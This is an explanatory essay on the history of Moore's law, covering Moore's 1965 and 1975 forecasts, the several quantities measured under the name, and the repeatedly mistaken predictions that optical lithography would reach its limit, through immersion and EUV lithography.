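# Moore's law and the failed predictions of its end

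## What Moore's law says and what it measures

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, the basic working part of a digital chip. The law is named after Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran research at the American chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In April 1965, Moore forecast in a trade magazine that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year until 1975. The law describes what the chip industry has achieved, and nothing in physics requires the doubling.

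Ten years already seemed a stretch to Moore, who in 2015 called the original extrapolation "pretty wild", according to Scientific American's *Moore's Law Keeps Going, Defying Expectations*. The growth has nevertheless lasted six decades, at about half the original pace since the mid-1970s. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* puts the average microprocessor at 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, which works out to a doubling every 2.03 years. Rubin, a processor for AI that Nvidia announced in January 2026, has 336 billion, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). A line from the 1971 figure to Rubin again gives a doubling about every two years. (Rubin is really two pieces of silicon in one package. Counting only one of them stretches the doubling time to 2.1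 years.)

Throughout this period people kept announcing the end of Moore's law. Intel's Mark Bohr joked that the end "is always 10 years away". The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes him and describes a more recent dispute. In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared the law dead, while Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, called it alive and well. *Moore on Moore* suggests that loose definitions cause some of this disagreement. That seems right, so the law needs to be defined carefully.

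### What a chip is and how manufacturers make one

Around 1960 engineers still wired most circuits by hand from separate transistors, resistors, capacitors and diodes. An integrated circuit, or chip, combines these components and their wiring in a single piece of silicon. Fairchild announced its first chip, which had four transistors, in 1961, according to *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, a 2015 history in IEEE Spectrum by the lithography specialist Chris Mack.

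Nearly all later digital chips use the MOS (metal-oxide-semiconductor) transistor, a switch that controls current through a channel of silicon between two contacts. An electrode called the gate sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer called the gate insulator. In the common type, a voltage on the gate draws charge into the channel and turns the switch on. Without the voltage, very little current flows.

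Manufacturers build many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cut it into separate chips, called dies. They print the circuit patterns by lithography. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive material, shine light on it through a patterned mask, and wash away part of the coating with a developer. The next step, such as etching or adding a material, then affects only the bare areas. Each layer needs its own mask. Moore's *Keynote Transcript* (2003) gives a count of five masks for early MOS chips and about 25 for those of the early 2000s. Some dies are always defective, and the fraction that work is called the yield.

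A process node is one generation of this manufacturing technology. Flamm (2004) explains in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* that each new node has typically shrunk the width of the smallest printable feature by about 30 percent. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, a component takes up about half the area it did before. In the early 1990s companies began naming nodes after feature sizes, but the names stopped matching any dimension on the chip long ago. On a "5 nm" chip, for example, neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart.

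### The argument of 1965

In 1965, integrated circuits were expensive, and their main customers were the US military and the space programme. Many engineers expected them to remain a niche product. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that they would become the cheapest way to make electronics, and the growth rate now known as Moore's law came out of that argument about cost.

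Packaging a chip cost far more than the silicon inside it, and the packaging cost was about the same whether the chip held five components or twenty. So for simple circuits, doubling the number of components nearly halved the cost per component.

Yield, the share of chips that work, limits how many components are worth putting on one chip. Only 10 to 20 percent of the individual transistors of the time worked. IEEE Spectrum explains that defects take up space, so a single flaw often ruined two adjacent transistors together, and a chip with eight transistors worked about as often as a lone transistor did. If each transistor had failed independently, a chip with six would have worked at best once in about 16,000 attempts, and integration would have been hopeless. Yield still falls as chips grow, because a flaw is more likely to land somewhere on a larger chip, and past some size the losses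 outweigh the savings on packaging.

Together the two effects give a U-shaped curve of cost per component. Moore drew the curve without a formula, but a simple one has the same shape. Suppose every attempted chip costs an amount *F*, and fatal flaws fall at random, one for every *m* components on average. A chip with *n* components then works with probability e^(−n/m), and the cost of each working component is

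cost per component = F × e^(n/m) / n

The cost per component is lowest when *n* equals *m*. With one flaw per 50 components, a component costs 0.12*F* on a 10-component chip, 0.054*F* on a 50-component chip and 0.27*F* on a 200-component chip. If engineers halve the rate of flaws, the minimum moves to 100 components and the cost of each falls by half. Cleaner manufacturing thus moves the bottom of the curve right and down, which is the movement Moore reported. Moore (1995) recalled in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that the minimum was at about ten components in 1962. It was at about 50 in 1965, and Moore's article of that year forecast 1,000 components for 1970, each at a tenth of the 1965 cost.

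Moore plotted five points to see how fast the minimum was moving. The first was Fairchild's planar transistor of 1959, which counts as one component, and the last was a chip with roughly 64 that the company was about to release. The vertical axis was logarithmic, with each step up representing a doubling. On such an axis, anything that grows by a constant percentage each year makes a straight line, and Moore's points lay close to one. The number of components had doubled six times in six years, from 1 to 64. Ten more doublings in the next ten years would bring it to 64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536, which Moore rounded to 65,000 components by 1975.

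Microprocessor Report (2004) objected that the published numbers are inconsistent, because 50 components doubled ten times make only 51,200. Starting from the 64-component chip removes that discrepancy, but not the one in the forecast for 1970, where the line gives 2,048 components and the text gives 1,000. Moore would probably not have minded, since he said in an interview with Gibbs (1997), in *Gordon E. Moore*, that precision "wasn't even important for the argument".

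Moore also checked whether anyone could build such a chip. With the tolerances already in use, components could sit two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows a quarter of a million per square inch. At that density, 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were an inch or more across. Heat also looked manageable, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component. Flamm stresses that this first version of Moore's law did not depend on making anything smaller.

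Harry Knowles of Westinghouse had made a bolder forecast than Moore's at a conference in 1964, predicting 250,000 logic gates (small circuits of several components each) on one wafer by 1974. Moore, who was in the audience, thought it ridiculous. In 1975 Intel was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components. That was half the number Moore had predicted, or one doubling short after ten years. Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, gave the trend its name.

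### Five quantities under one name

In 1995 Moore remarked that "Moore's law" had come to refer to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that forms a straight line on a logarithmic plot. People use the term for at least five quantities, which can diverge.

Moore's original measure was the number of components per chip at which the cost per component is lowest. Most people now quote the highest count on any chip instead. Moore defended a version of this substitution, arguing that the cost per component rises so steeply beyond the cheapest point that the most complex chip on sale should never be far past it. The unit has also changed from components to transistors. In 1965, "components" included resistors and diodes, and many early chips had more resistors than transistors. MOS circuits need few components other than transistors, so people switched to counting transistors.

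The number of transistors on a chip can rise without an increase in density, the number per unit of area, if the chip gets bigger. Moore's 1965 spacing works out to about 390 components per square millimetre. Each of Rubin's two dies measures around 800 square millimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026), which implies some 210 million transistors per square millimetre. On this rough comparison, density doubled every 3.2 years. The count doubled every 1.9 years, rising from 64 components to 336 billion transistors over the same 61 years. It grew faster than density because the silicon area increased and less of it was wasted.

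Then there is cost per transistor, the quantity that Moore's article was really about. Flamm ties it to the other two with an identity:

cost per component = (cost per area of silicon × area of the chip) / components per chip

The cost per component depends on the cost of the chip as well as the number of components on it, so a forecast of the count alone doesn't determine it. If chips grew as fast as their component counts and the price of silicon stayed the same, components would get no cheaper. In Flamm's simplified example, the count quadruples every three years, the chip doubles in area and silicon costs the same per unit of area, so the cost per component halves in three years, or falls 21 percent a year. Actual costs fell faster than that for long periods. Moore put the average price of a transistor at about a dollar in the late 1960s and a fifth of a millionth of a dollar some 35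 years later. By 2015 the decline had slowed. According to an estimate in IEEE Spectrum, processed silicon was getting about 10 percent more expensive per unit of area each year while the area per transistor shrank by about 25 percent, which still made transistors roughly 17 percent cheaper every year. Mack thought that transistor costs might soon start to rise. The definition that Intel publishes still includes a condition on cost, with transistor counts doubling "with minimal rise in cost".

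Clock speed is the rate of the timing signal that steps a processor through its work. It climbed for decades as transistors shrank, then stalled in the mid-2000s. When Intel backed away from faster versions of its Pentium 4 processor, some commentators took this for the end of Moore's law. Microprocessor Report pointed out that the law concerns the number of components, which was still rising.

Computing performance is how much useful work a processor does per second. It is what most buyers care about and what reporters often have in mind. It depends on the transistor count, the clock speed, and how well designers use the transistors. According to figures Moore presented, the performance of Intel's processors improved by about 50 percent a year from the first microprocessor in 1971 to 2003.

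### Twelve, eighteen or twenty-four months

Moore published a doubling time of one year in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975. The figure people quote most often may be eighteen months, which didn't come from Moore. He attributed it to an Intel colleague, Dave House, who reasoned that if the transistor count doubled every two years and the transistors also got faster, performance should double in about eighteen months. Flamm traces the figure to memory chips, whose capacity typically quadrupled every three years and so doubled every eighteen months. According to Microprocessor Report, people split the difference between twelve and twenty-four months. Different people may have arrived at the figure in each of these ways, but House's version describes performance, while the memory-chip version describes the number of components.

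Converting a doubling time into a yearly rate takes one formula. A quantity that starts at N₀ and doubles every *T* years reaches

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

after *t* years, so it grows each year by a factor of 2^(1/T). For *T* = 2 that factor is the square root of 2, about 1.41, or 41 percent a year. In the other direction, *T* is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) for a yearly growth rate *g*. Moore's 50 percent a year for performance gives 1.71 years, or between 20 and 21 months. Taking logarithms of the formula also shows where the straight line comes from:

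log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T

The right-hand side rises by the same amount, 1/T, every year.

Lines that look alike on a logarithmic plot can give very different values. The last column of the table gives the predictions Microprocessor Report calculated for 2004, starting from 50 components in 1965.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in ten years | Prediction for 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,024-fold | 27.4 trillion |
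| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold | 3.3 billion |
| 24 months | 41% | 32-fold | 37 million |

Microprocessor Report judged the 24-month version of Moore's law the most accurate, and complained that people could pick whichever of three doubling periods suited their data. But no single period fits well from 1965 onwards, because the pace changed. Doubling every two years from the 32,000 components of 1975 gives about 740 million for 2004. Intel's leading processors that year had between 125 million and 592 million transistors, so the estimate is reasonably close to the largest.

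## Moore's own 1975 forecast of a slower rate

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) told a conference of chip engineers that annual doubling would soon slow to a doubling about every two years. He reached this forecast by asking what had caused the growth so far and which of those causes could continue.

Growth slowed about five years earlier than Moore forecast, and the new pace was somewhat faster than the doubling every two years he expected. He could have avoided both errors by sticking to the figures in the paper.

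### What had caused the growth

A chip can hold more components because the chip is bigger, because each component is smaller, or because less of the area goes to waste. Flamm writes Moore's analysis as an identity:

components per chip = k × area of chip / area per component

"Area per component" here means the area implied by the fineness of the printed lines, which is proportional to the square of their average width and spacing. Moore called the remaining factor, *k*, "device and circuit cleverness".

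Moore estimated how much each source of growth in the number of components per chip had contributed between 1959 and 1975. The area of the largest chips had increased about 20-fold and finer lines had increased density about 32-fold, which together account for a 640-fold increase. Doubling every year for 16 years gives a 65,536-fold increase, and Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness.

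It is easier to compare the three in doublings, because logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log₂ 65,536 = log₂ 32 + log₂ 20 + log₂ 102

16 = 5 + 4.3 + 6.7

Cleverness had supplied 6.7 of the 16 doublings, more than either finer lines or bigger chips.

The cleverness factor is a leftover, so it absorbs every error in the other numbers. For instance, the figure of 65,536 components is a point on the trend line, while the chip Moore plotted for 1975 had about 32,000. Using that count in the identity lowers the cleverness factor to about 51, or 5.7 doublings. The forecast is more reliable than the cleverness factor because it rests on the two size factors, which Moore estimated from actual chips.

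### Why cleverness was nearly used up

On early chips, wiring and the barriers that isolated components from one another took up much of the area. Fairchild's Isoplanar process, which used oxide as the barrier, needed less silicon, according to *1966*, the Computer History Museum's page on early semiconductor memory. Fairchild used it in a 256-bit memory chip in 1971. MOS circuits also allowed tighter packing, and designers shrank the components towards the smallest size that manufacturing tolerances permitted.

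Savings of this kind end once a chip has no wasted area left. Moore thought the industry was close to that point because of the last chip on the graph, a 16,384-bit memory built as a charge-coupled device (CCD).

Kornstein explains how Intel's CCD memory worked in *The CCD Memory in Microcomputer Systems*. A positive voltage on a gate creates a "potential well" in the silicon beneath it, which can hold a small packet of charge. The presence or absence of charge represents one bit. To move the packet, the chip raises the voltage on the neighbouring gates, which widens the well, then lowers the voltage on the original gate, which pushes the charge along. Intel's chip had 64 such chains, each holding 256 bits that circulated past a point where the chip could read or rewrite them. Unlike the gates of ordinary transistors, those in a CCD chain need no contacts between them, so they can sit at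 the minimum spacing.

Moore concluded that cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, which looks reasonable, or even generous. In *Device Design for CCD Digital Memory*, the Fairchild engineer Amelio says that storage cells typically covered 50 to 60 percent of a CCD memory chip, compared with 30 to 40 percent of an ordinary memory chip. Even if cells covered the whole CCD chip, it could therefore hold at most twice as many cells of the same size.

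Moore saw no such limit on the two size factors. The defects that limited chip size were not fundamental, and engineers could keep reducing them for as long as it paid. Extending the trend to 1980 gave a chip about 0.3 inches on a side, which was small compared with the three-inch wafers already in use. Moore expected no basic problems with the lines until their average width and spacing reached a micrometre or less. They were at five micrometres in 1975, which left room for at least a 25-fold increase in density.

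### Two years or twenty months

The size factors alone, without cleverness, had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 20.6 months. (Flamm dates the same figures to 1960–1975, which would make it one every 19 months.) Moore nevertheless forecast a doubling every two years in his paper.

The difference comes from rounding. Moore explained in 1995 that he had attributed half the progress to bigger chips and finer lines in the paper, although their share was "more like 60 percent", because the data didn't seem good enough to justify the extra precision. The 60 percent is about right, since 9.3 is 58 percent of 16. Half of one doubling a year is one doubling every two years. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), Moore likewise wrote that cleverness had contributed "nearly half", which he rounded up for simplicity.

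Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) converts the three factors into yearly rates. Finer lines added about 25 percent a year, bigger chips 20 percent and cleverness 33 percent, and 1.25 × 1.20 × 1.33 is almost exactly 2. The two size factors alone give 50 percent a year, which again means a doubling every 20 to 21 months. But the article says Moore later corrected the 50 percent to 60, giving a doubling in about 18 months. This treats Moore's 60 percent as a yearly growth rate, when it was a share of the total progress. Memory chips did later double at roughly that pace, but the decomposition doesn't predict it.

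### The memory chips that delayed the forecast

Moore expected growth to slow around 1980, not immediately, as it should have if the 1975 chip had almost no waste left to remove. He delayed the slowdown because of products that few people outside Intel knew about. Intel had a 64-kilobit CCD memory almost ready to announce and was working on a 256-kilobit one. Moore counted two components per bit, so the 64-kilobit chip had more than 128,000 components. He expected a few chips like that to keep the industry growing at the old rate for a while.

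Moore told the story this way two decades later. The 1975 paper doesn't mention the unreleased chips, but it allows for another factor of four from cleverness, which implies about the same date. A factor of four is two doublings, which would take a little under five years at the old rate of 6.7 doublings in 16 years. Perhaps Moore chose the allowance with the new chips in mind.

Intel's competitors were optimistic about CCDs too. CCD memory was slow because the data had to circulate, but it seemed likely to be cheap enough to fill the gap between ordinary memory chips and spinning disks. Amelio predicted that by 1980 manufacturers would ship more bits of CCD memory per year than of any other semiconductor memory.

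Then engineers noticed that memory chips were occasionally losing bits at random. *Alpha-particle-induced soft errors in dynamic memories* (May and Woods, 1979) traced the errors at Intel to the packaging, which contained a few parts per million of uranium and thorium. These elements emit alpha particles as they decay. A particle that enters the silicon knocks electrons loose, and if enough come loose near a stored bit, the bit can flip.

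The errors also affected DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard type of memory chip, which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. CCDs were especially vulnerable because they respond to small amounts of stray charge, which is also why they make good image sensors. Intel used its CCDs to study the problem and to test solutions for DRAM. It never released a second CCD memory.

Radiation may not be the whole explanation. Toombs (1978), in *Solid state*, an article by an engineer at Texas Instruments, lists 64-kilobit CCD memories among the products then on sale, so other companies did bring the next generation to market, but it failed. Computer History Museum's *1977*, a page on forgotten memories, includes CCDs among the technologies that many vendors announced with great publicity but could not make succeed. Price probably played a part. Amelio thought that CCD memory had to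 cost between a quarter and a half as much as ordinary memory to be viable, yet conceded that a CCD cell typically took up 60 to 70 percent of the area of a DRAM cell. The rest of the saving had to come from simpler surrounding circuits and new layouts. Meanwhile, DRAM was improving. According to the Computer History Museum, DRAM designers had reduced the number of transistors per bit from between four and six to three, and then to one in a 16-kilobit chip of 1976.

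### How the forecast turned out

Without the new CCDs, growth slowed immediately. According to Semiconductor Digest, a 64-kilobit DRAM should have appeared in 1976 on the old trend, but it arrived in 1979. DRAM capacity then kept quadrupling about every three years, which is why Flamm calls the 1975 forecast "excessively pessimistic". Semiconductor Digest's description of the forecast as both too generous and too pessimistic is more accurate, because Moore expected the slowdown too late and overestimated its severity.

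The two errors partly cancel, as the table shows. Each forecast starts from 32,768 components in 1975. In the last row, each bit of DRAM counts as two components, a transistor and a capacitor. The figures in that row assume a one-megabit chip in 1985, based on three-year steps from 1979, and a 64-megabit chip in 1995, when Moore expected one to go on sale.

| Doubling time | Components in 1985 | Components in 1995 |
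|---|---|---|
| One year until 1980, then two years (Moore's forecast) | 5.9 million | 190 million |
| Two years from 1975 | 1.0 million | 34 million |
| 20.6 months from 1975 (size factors alone) | 1.9 million | 105 million |
| DRAM chips | 2.1 million | 134 million |

The unrounded calculation is the closest at both dates. Moore reached the same conclusion in 1995, after plotting twenty years of chips against the line that the size factors implied and finding that it fitted very well. He regretted having instead published a forecast "based on too much information", and in 2006 he summed up the problem as "I knew too much".

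In 2006 Moore said that a doubling every two years, starting in 1975, would have been much more accurate than the published version. I doubt this holds for long.

If Moore had forecast doubling every two years from 1975 instead of 1980, his forecast would have been half the actual number of components per chip for 1985 and a quarter of it for 1995. His published forecast was almost three times the actual number for 1985 but only about 40 percent too high for 1995, because the five extra years of fast growth happened to make up for a later growth rate that was too slow.

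Moore got the new rate nearly right by analyzing its causes, but his inside knowledge led him to misjudge when it would begin. Knowing which products are in development is different from knowing which will work and sell. This is only one episode, however, and the outcome depended on an accident of packaging. If CCD memories had succeeded, Moore's forecast of a delay might have looked wise.

Not all the causes developed as Moore expected. Moore reported in 1995 that line widths had stayed almost exactly on their old trend, and that chip area had grown only slightly more slowly than before. Flamm's figures for DRAM show a larger slowdown in chip area. Between 1974 and 1995 the average DRAM chip grew by a factor of about 1.4 per three-year generation, whereas Moore's 1975 trend implies about 1.75. Finer lines doubled the density in each generation, so finer lines and larger chips together multiplied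 the number of components by 2.8, a doubling only every 24 months. The rest of the fourfold increase per generation came from cleverness, which Moore had expected to contribute very little. For about a decade DRAM designers had mostly shrunk the design of the mid-1970s. In the late 1980s they began to build memory cells in three dimensions, and extra layers of wiring let them pack components more tightly.

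Splitting a trend into causes also replaces one extrapolation with several, each of which needs its own justification. Moore observed in his 1975 paper that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and could be expected to keep growing. A colleague at Intel later pointed out that this implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. In the early 2000s, the industry was adopting wafers of about 12 inches.

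## The repeated forecast that optical lithography would fail

Moore's 1975 forecast relied on finer lines, which chipmakers print with light. Many specialists believed that light could not print lines much narrower than a micrometre, and over the next two decades experts put the end of optical lithography at about 1.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.18 micrometres. Optical machines passed all four limits, and by 2008 they could print features of 0.037 micrometres (37 nanometres). Lithographers had a joke law that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away. *FAB Expectations*, an article from the international optics society SPIE, traces the joke to a 1997 handbook.

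The forecasters usually had the right formula. They put the wrong numbers into it.

### The resolution formula

A lithography machine projects an image of the mask onto the wafer. Light spreads out as it passes through the openings in the mask, and it spreads more widely when the pattern is finer. If the lens catches too little of this light, the pattern disappears from the image. The finest set of parallel lines that a machine can print has

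half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the lens brings to a point on the wafer. It equals n sin θ, where θ is half the angle of the cone and n is the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer. For air n is 1, so the NA of a lens working in air cannot exceed 1. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the mask, the direction of the light, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer (the resist) and how well the factory controls its process.

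For a single exposure, k₁ cannot go below 0.25. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, gives the same limit. It comes from how a repeating pattern scatters light. Lines that repeat every distance *P* send one beam straight on and others off to the sides, at angles whose sine is a multiple of wavelength/*P*. Interference between beams forms the image of the lines, so the lens has to collect at least two. If light hits the mask head-on, the first side beam has to fit inside the cone of light the lens accepts, which makes the smallest half-pitch (*P*/2) 0.5 × wavelength/NA. If the light comes in at a slant, the straight beam can pass through one edge of the lens and a side beam through the opposite edge. The sines of their angles can then differ by twice as much, which lowers 0.5 to 0.25.

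A second formula gives the depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength / NA²

Wafers are never perfectly flat, so the depth of focus, the range of distances over which the image stays sharp, can't be too small. Halving the wavelength halves both the half-pitch and the depth of focus. Doubling the numerical aperture also halves the half-pitch, but it cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. For this reason, wider lenses looked like a poor way to get finer lines in the 1970s.

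### The one-micrometre barrier

Henderson (1994) interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry for *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, which reconstructs the reasoning behind the early forecasts. In 1977 experts took the largest practical aperture to be 0.167 and k₁ to be about 1. Machines of the time used 436-nanometre light from mercury lamps, which gives a half-pitch of 436/0.167 nanometres, or about 2.6 micrometres. Experts doubted that they could use wavelengths much shorter than 240 nanometres, which put the limit at about 1.4 micrometres. (Henderson calls the 240-nanometre light the "i-line", but the i-line of a mercury lamp is at 365 nanometres, which would have put the limit at 2.2 micrometres.) The experts expected X-ray or electron-beam machines to then take over before the end of the decade, by which Henderson seems to mean the 1980s.

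The depth of focus appeared to confirm the limit. Chipmakers wanted it to be at least three times the size of the smallest feature. Dividing the second formula by the first gives

depth of focus / half-pitch = (k₂/k₁) / NA

With k₂ at 0.5 and k₁ at 1, the ratio is 3 when the aperture is 0.167. So the best available lenses were already as wide as chipmakers could tolerate, and the two arguments must have seemed to support each other.

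All the assumptions except the one about wavelength soon failed. An aperture of 0.167 was close to the maximum for the leading machines of the 1970s, which formed the image with curved mirrors. Machines with glass lenses arrived in 1978. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon entered the business in the early 1980s and found ways to make those lenses much wider. Chipmakers also learned to work with less depth of focus. By 1994 the leading factories accepted a ratio of about 1 instead of 3, which allows an aperture of 0.5. Better resists and tighter process control reduced k₁ to about 0.8 in production, and to 0.5 in the laboratory. By October 1991 factories were printing lines narrower than 0.8 micrometres, according to Physics Today's *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X‐Ray Lithography* (1991).

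Henderson argues that experts mistook current performance for a physical limit. They had spent years making small improvements to one type of machine and had come to take its lenses and its users' habits for granted. The aperture of 0.167 fits this explanation well, since the figure described a particular design and not light in general.

Not all experts agreed, however. In *The Development of Device Lithography*, Herriott (1983) wrote that optical systems were still the only candidates for high-volume production, and that manufacturers had already developed optical machines for one-micrometre features. People remember the forecast of a one-micrometre barrier partly because it was wrong, and a list of failed forecasts will leave out experts like Herriott.

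### The limits forecast in the 1990s

The next forecasts took better lenses into account. In 1991 Physics Today reported that optical lithography might print features smaller than 0.25 micrometres, enough for two more generations of memory chips, and that the following generation would probably need X-rays. In 1994 Henderson's experts put the limit at around 0.2 micrometres, which, at the rate of progress then, meant that a replacement would be needed within three or four years.

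In 1995 Moore told a conference of lithographers that he did not see "any way that conventional optics carries us any further" than 0.18 micrometres. He admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but thought that this time the problem lay in the materials, because below 0.2 micrometres chipmakers would need radiation that almost everything absorbs. About two years later, in the interview with Gibbs, he expected optics to reach 0.18 and probably 0.13 micrometres.

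Moore's argument in 1995 seems to assume that the wavelength has to shrink along with the lines, but lines can shrink at the same wavelength if k₁ falls. In December 2002 Hogan reported in a photonics magazine that machines routinely printed lines less than 200 nanometres wide, although the most common machines used light with a longer wavelength, 248 nanometres.

Several techniques made this possible. Slanted light, as explained above, lowers the minimum k₁ from 0.5 to 0.25. A phase-shifting mask can have the same effect. It delays the light passing through every second opening by half a wavelength, so that light from neighbouring openings cancels out in the dark gap between them. Engineers also distort the mask to compensate for distortions in the image. Moore mentioned adding little spikes to the corners of a rectangle, which would otherwise print rounded. According to Goossens, a speaker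 from ASML at a 2026 workshop, k₁ has fallen from around 1.00 to below 0.30 for the most critical layers.

In 1995 Moore also listed uneven surfaces among the "formidable" problems. In the later interview he described a solution already in use, chemical-mechanical polishing, which grinds each layer flat before the next one is added. He praised it for allowing more layers of wiring, but a flat surface also needs less depth of focus.

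### Why X-rays and electron beams lost

Both of the expected successors could print finer lines than light could. Pease noted in 2005 that researchers had used an electron beam to make lines under 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and a 10-nanometre feature in 1963. Chipmakers kept using light for mass production because resolution was only one of their requirements.

An electron beam draws a pattern bit by bit, while light exposes a large area at once. A modern wafer, 300 millimetres across, can fit about 50 trillion squares 37 nanometres on a side. An optical machine of 2008 could expose more than 100 wafers an hour. To match it, a single beam would have to cover over a trillion squares a second. Halving the size of the features quadruples the number of squares, so electron beams fall further behind with each generation. They found a lasting use in making masks, because a mask is drawn once and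 then used to make many thousands of chips. IBM and Nikon tried to speed up the process by projecting a whole pattern with electrons. Nikon had aimed for production machines by 2004, according to Semiconductor Digest, but that technology also lost to optical lithography.

X-ray lithography is fast in principle, since it also exposes a whole area at once, and X-rays have a wavelength of only a few nanometres or less. But the mask caused problems. Optical machines typically use a mask with a pattern five times larger than the one on the chip and shrink the image with a lens. X-ray machines had no such lens, so every line on the mask had to be as fine as the line on the chip. The mask's pattern also had to be thick enough to stop X-rays, which made its features much taller than they were wide. Powerful X-ray sources were also extremely expensive, and many designs relied on a synchrotron, a ring-shaped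 particle accelerator.

Meanwhile optics kept improving. Henderson found that engineers designed the first X-ray machines for features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres. By 1994 the machines needed to reach about 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying, and IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on them. A post on the trade forum SemiWiki attributes the project mostly to the false belief that optics would stop at 0.25 micrometres. That is probably too simple, because X-rays would have had the same mask problem even if optics had stopped there, although chipmakers would then have had a much stronger reason to solve it.

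Pease concludes that a new technology has to be ten times better than an established one to replace it. The history of X-ray lithography suggests one reason, which is that a successor takes a decade or more to develop and has to beat what the old technology can do by then.

### Water instead of a shorter wavelength

By 2003 the best machines used 193-nanometre light from argon fluoride lasers, and chipmakers planned to move to 157-nanometre light from fluorine lasers in 2007. Makers of the new lenses turned to calcium fluoride crystals. *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003), a report in Opto & Laser Europe, describes how calcium fluoride turned out to be birefringent, which means it bends light by different amounts depending on the light's polarization and so blurs the image. This effect is a property of the material, though engineers had blamed stress in the crystals and expected better crystals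 to cure it.

The problem could be solved by combining crystals in two orientations. But a lens-quality crystal took about three months to make, and the extra work delayed the project by six to twelve months. The masks and the films that protect them from dust were late too. Intel, an early champion of the technology, dropped it in May 2003. The lens maker Schott insisted that it could deliver suitable lenses by 2007, and IBM and Texas Instruments continued to support 157-nanometre light in public. It's hard to say whether Schott was right, because by then chipmakers had a better option.

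The better option was to put water between the lens and the wafer. IBM researchers had described the idea for lithography in the 1980s. According to Hofman (2023), *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law*, a history published by ASML, it came up again in December 2001 at a conference about the difficulties with 157-nanometre light. Lin (2006) explained in *Optical lithography* that lenses for 193-nanometre light were stuck at an aperture of 0.93, close to the maximum of 1 in air. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 for this light, which raises the maximum by the same factor. Equivalently, the wavelength shrinks to 193/1.44, or 134 nanometres, inside the water. Lin, then at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, later pointed out in *Immersion & EUV Lithography* that this beats 157-nanometre light in air.

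Chipmakers could also keep their existing masks and resists. The difficulty was the water, because bubbles under the lens spoiled the image and stray droplets damaged the resist. ASML's engineers designed a ring around the end of the lens to hold the water in place while the wafer moved quickly underneath. The company produced its first convincing images in the autumn of 2003 and a machine for volume production, with a numerical aperture of 1.2, in 2006. *Status of 157-nm optical lithography* (2005) concluded that 157-nanometre light had developed too slowly to keep immersion from overtaking it.

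Moore had therefore been right in 1995 to expect trouble with materials at shorter wavelengths. But chipmakers avoided it by staying at 193 nanometres.

Even with water, 193-nanometre light reaches its limit at about 37 nanometres, the value the formula gives for an aperture of 1.3 and the minimum k₁ of 0.25. Chipmakers got past this limit by splitting a dense pattern between two or more masks. With two masks, the first exposure prints every second line, at a spacing the machine can handle, and the second prints the lines in between. The formula then limits only each exposure, not the finished pattern. Chipmakers must pay for the extra masks and steps, and line up the exposures to within a few nanometres.

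### Extreme ultraviolet light

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about one-fourteenth of the 193 nanometres used in deep ultraviolet lithography. Almost everything absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is also a mirror. Researchers originally called the light "soft X-rays". Moore joked that it needed a new name because X-rays had "gotten enough of a bad name".

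The table applies the resolution formula to four types of machine. The k₁ values for the last two follow from the half-pitches ASML publishes in *EUV lithography systems*. The k₁ for immersion is a typical value for critical layers.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | k₁ | Half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror-based machine, late 1970s | 436 nm | 0.167 | 1.0 | 2,610 nm |
| Immersion machine, 2006 | 193 nm | 1.2 | 0.30 | 48 nm |
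| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.33 | 8 nm |

Between the first two rows, the half-pitch fell by a factor of 54. By the formula, shorter wavelengths contributed a factor of 2.3, larger apertures 7.2 and the lower k₁ 3.3. Forecasters in the late 1970s had treated wavelength as the only term with much room to improve, but it contributed the least. Lines kept getting finer as the main source of improvement moved from wider lenses to better masks to immersion in water. A mechanism switch is a change of this kind, in which the technical cause of progress changes while the measured trend continues.

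EUV improved resolution by shortening the wavelength again, but it lost much of the earlier gain in aperture. As a result, light with a wavelength 14 times shorter printed lines less than four times finer.

Forecasts were too pessimistic about optical lithography but too optimistic about EUV. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, once predicted volume production in 2006. In August 2004, Intel announced that it was working towards EUV manufacturing in 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography shootout leaves one technology standing*, published at about the same time, also gave 2009, with a possible delay until 2012 if immersion succeeded. The 2003 industry roadmap gave 2013. The first commercial product with an EUV-made chip, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019. That year, Benschop told a workshop that the technology was "13 years late" (Hofman, *Making EUV*, 2022).

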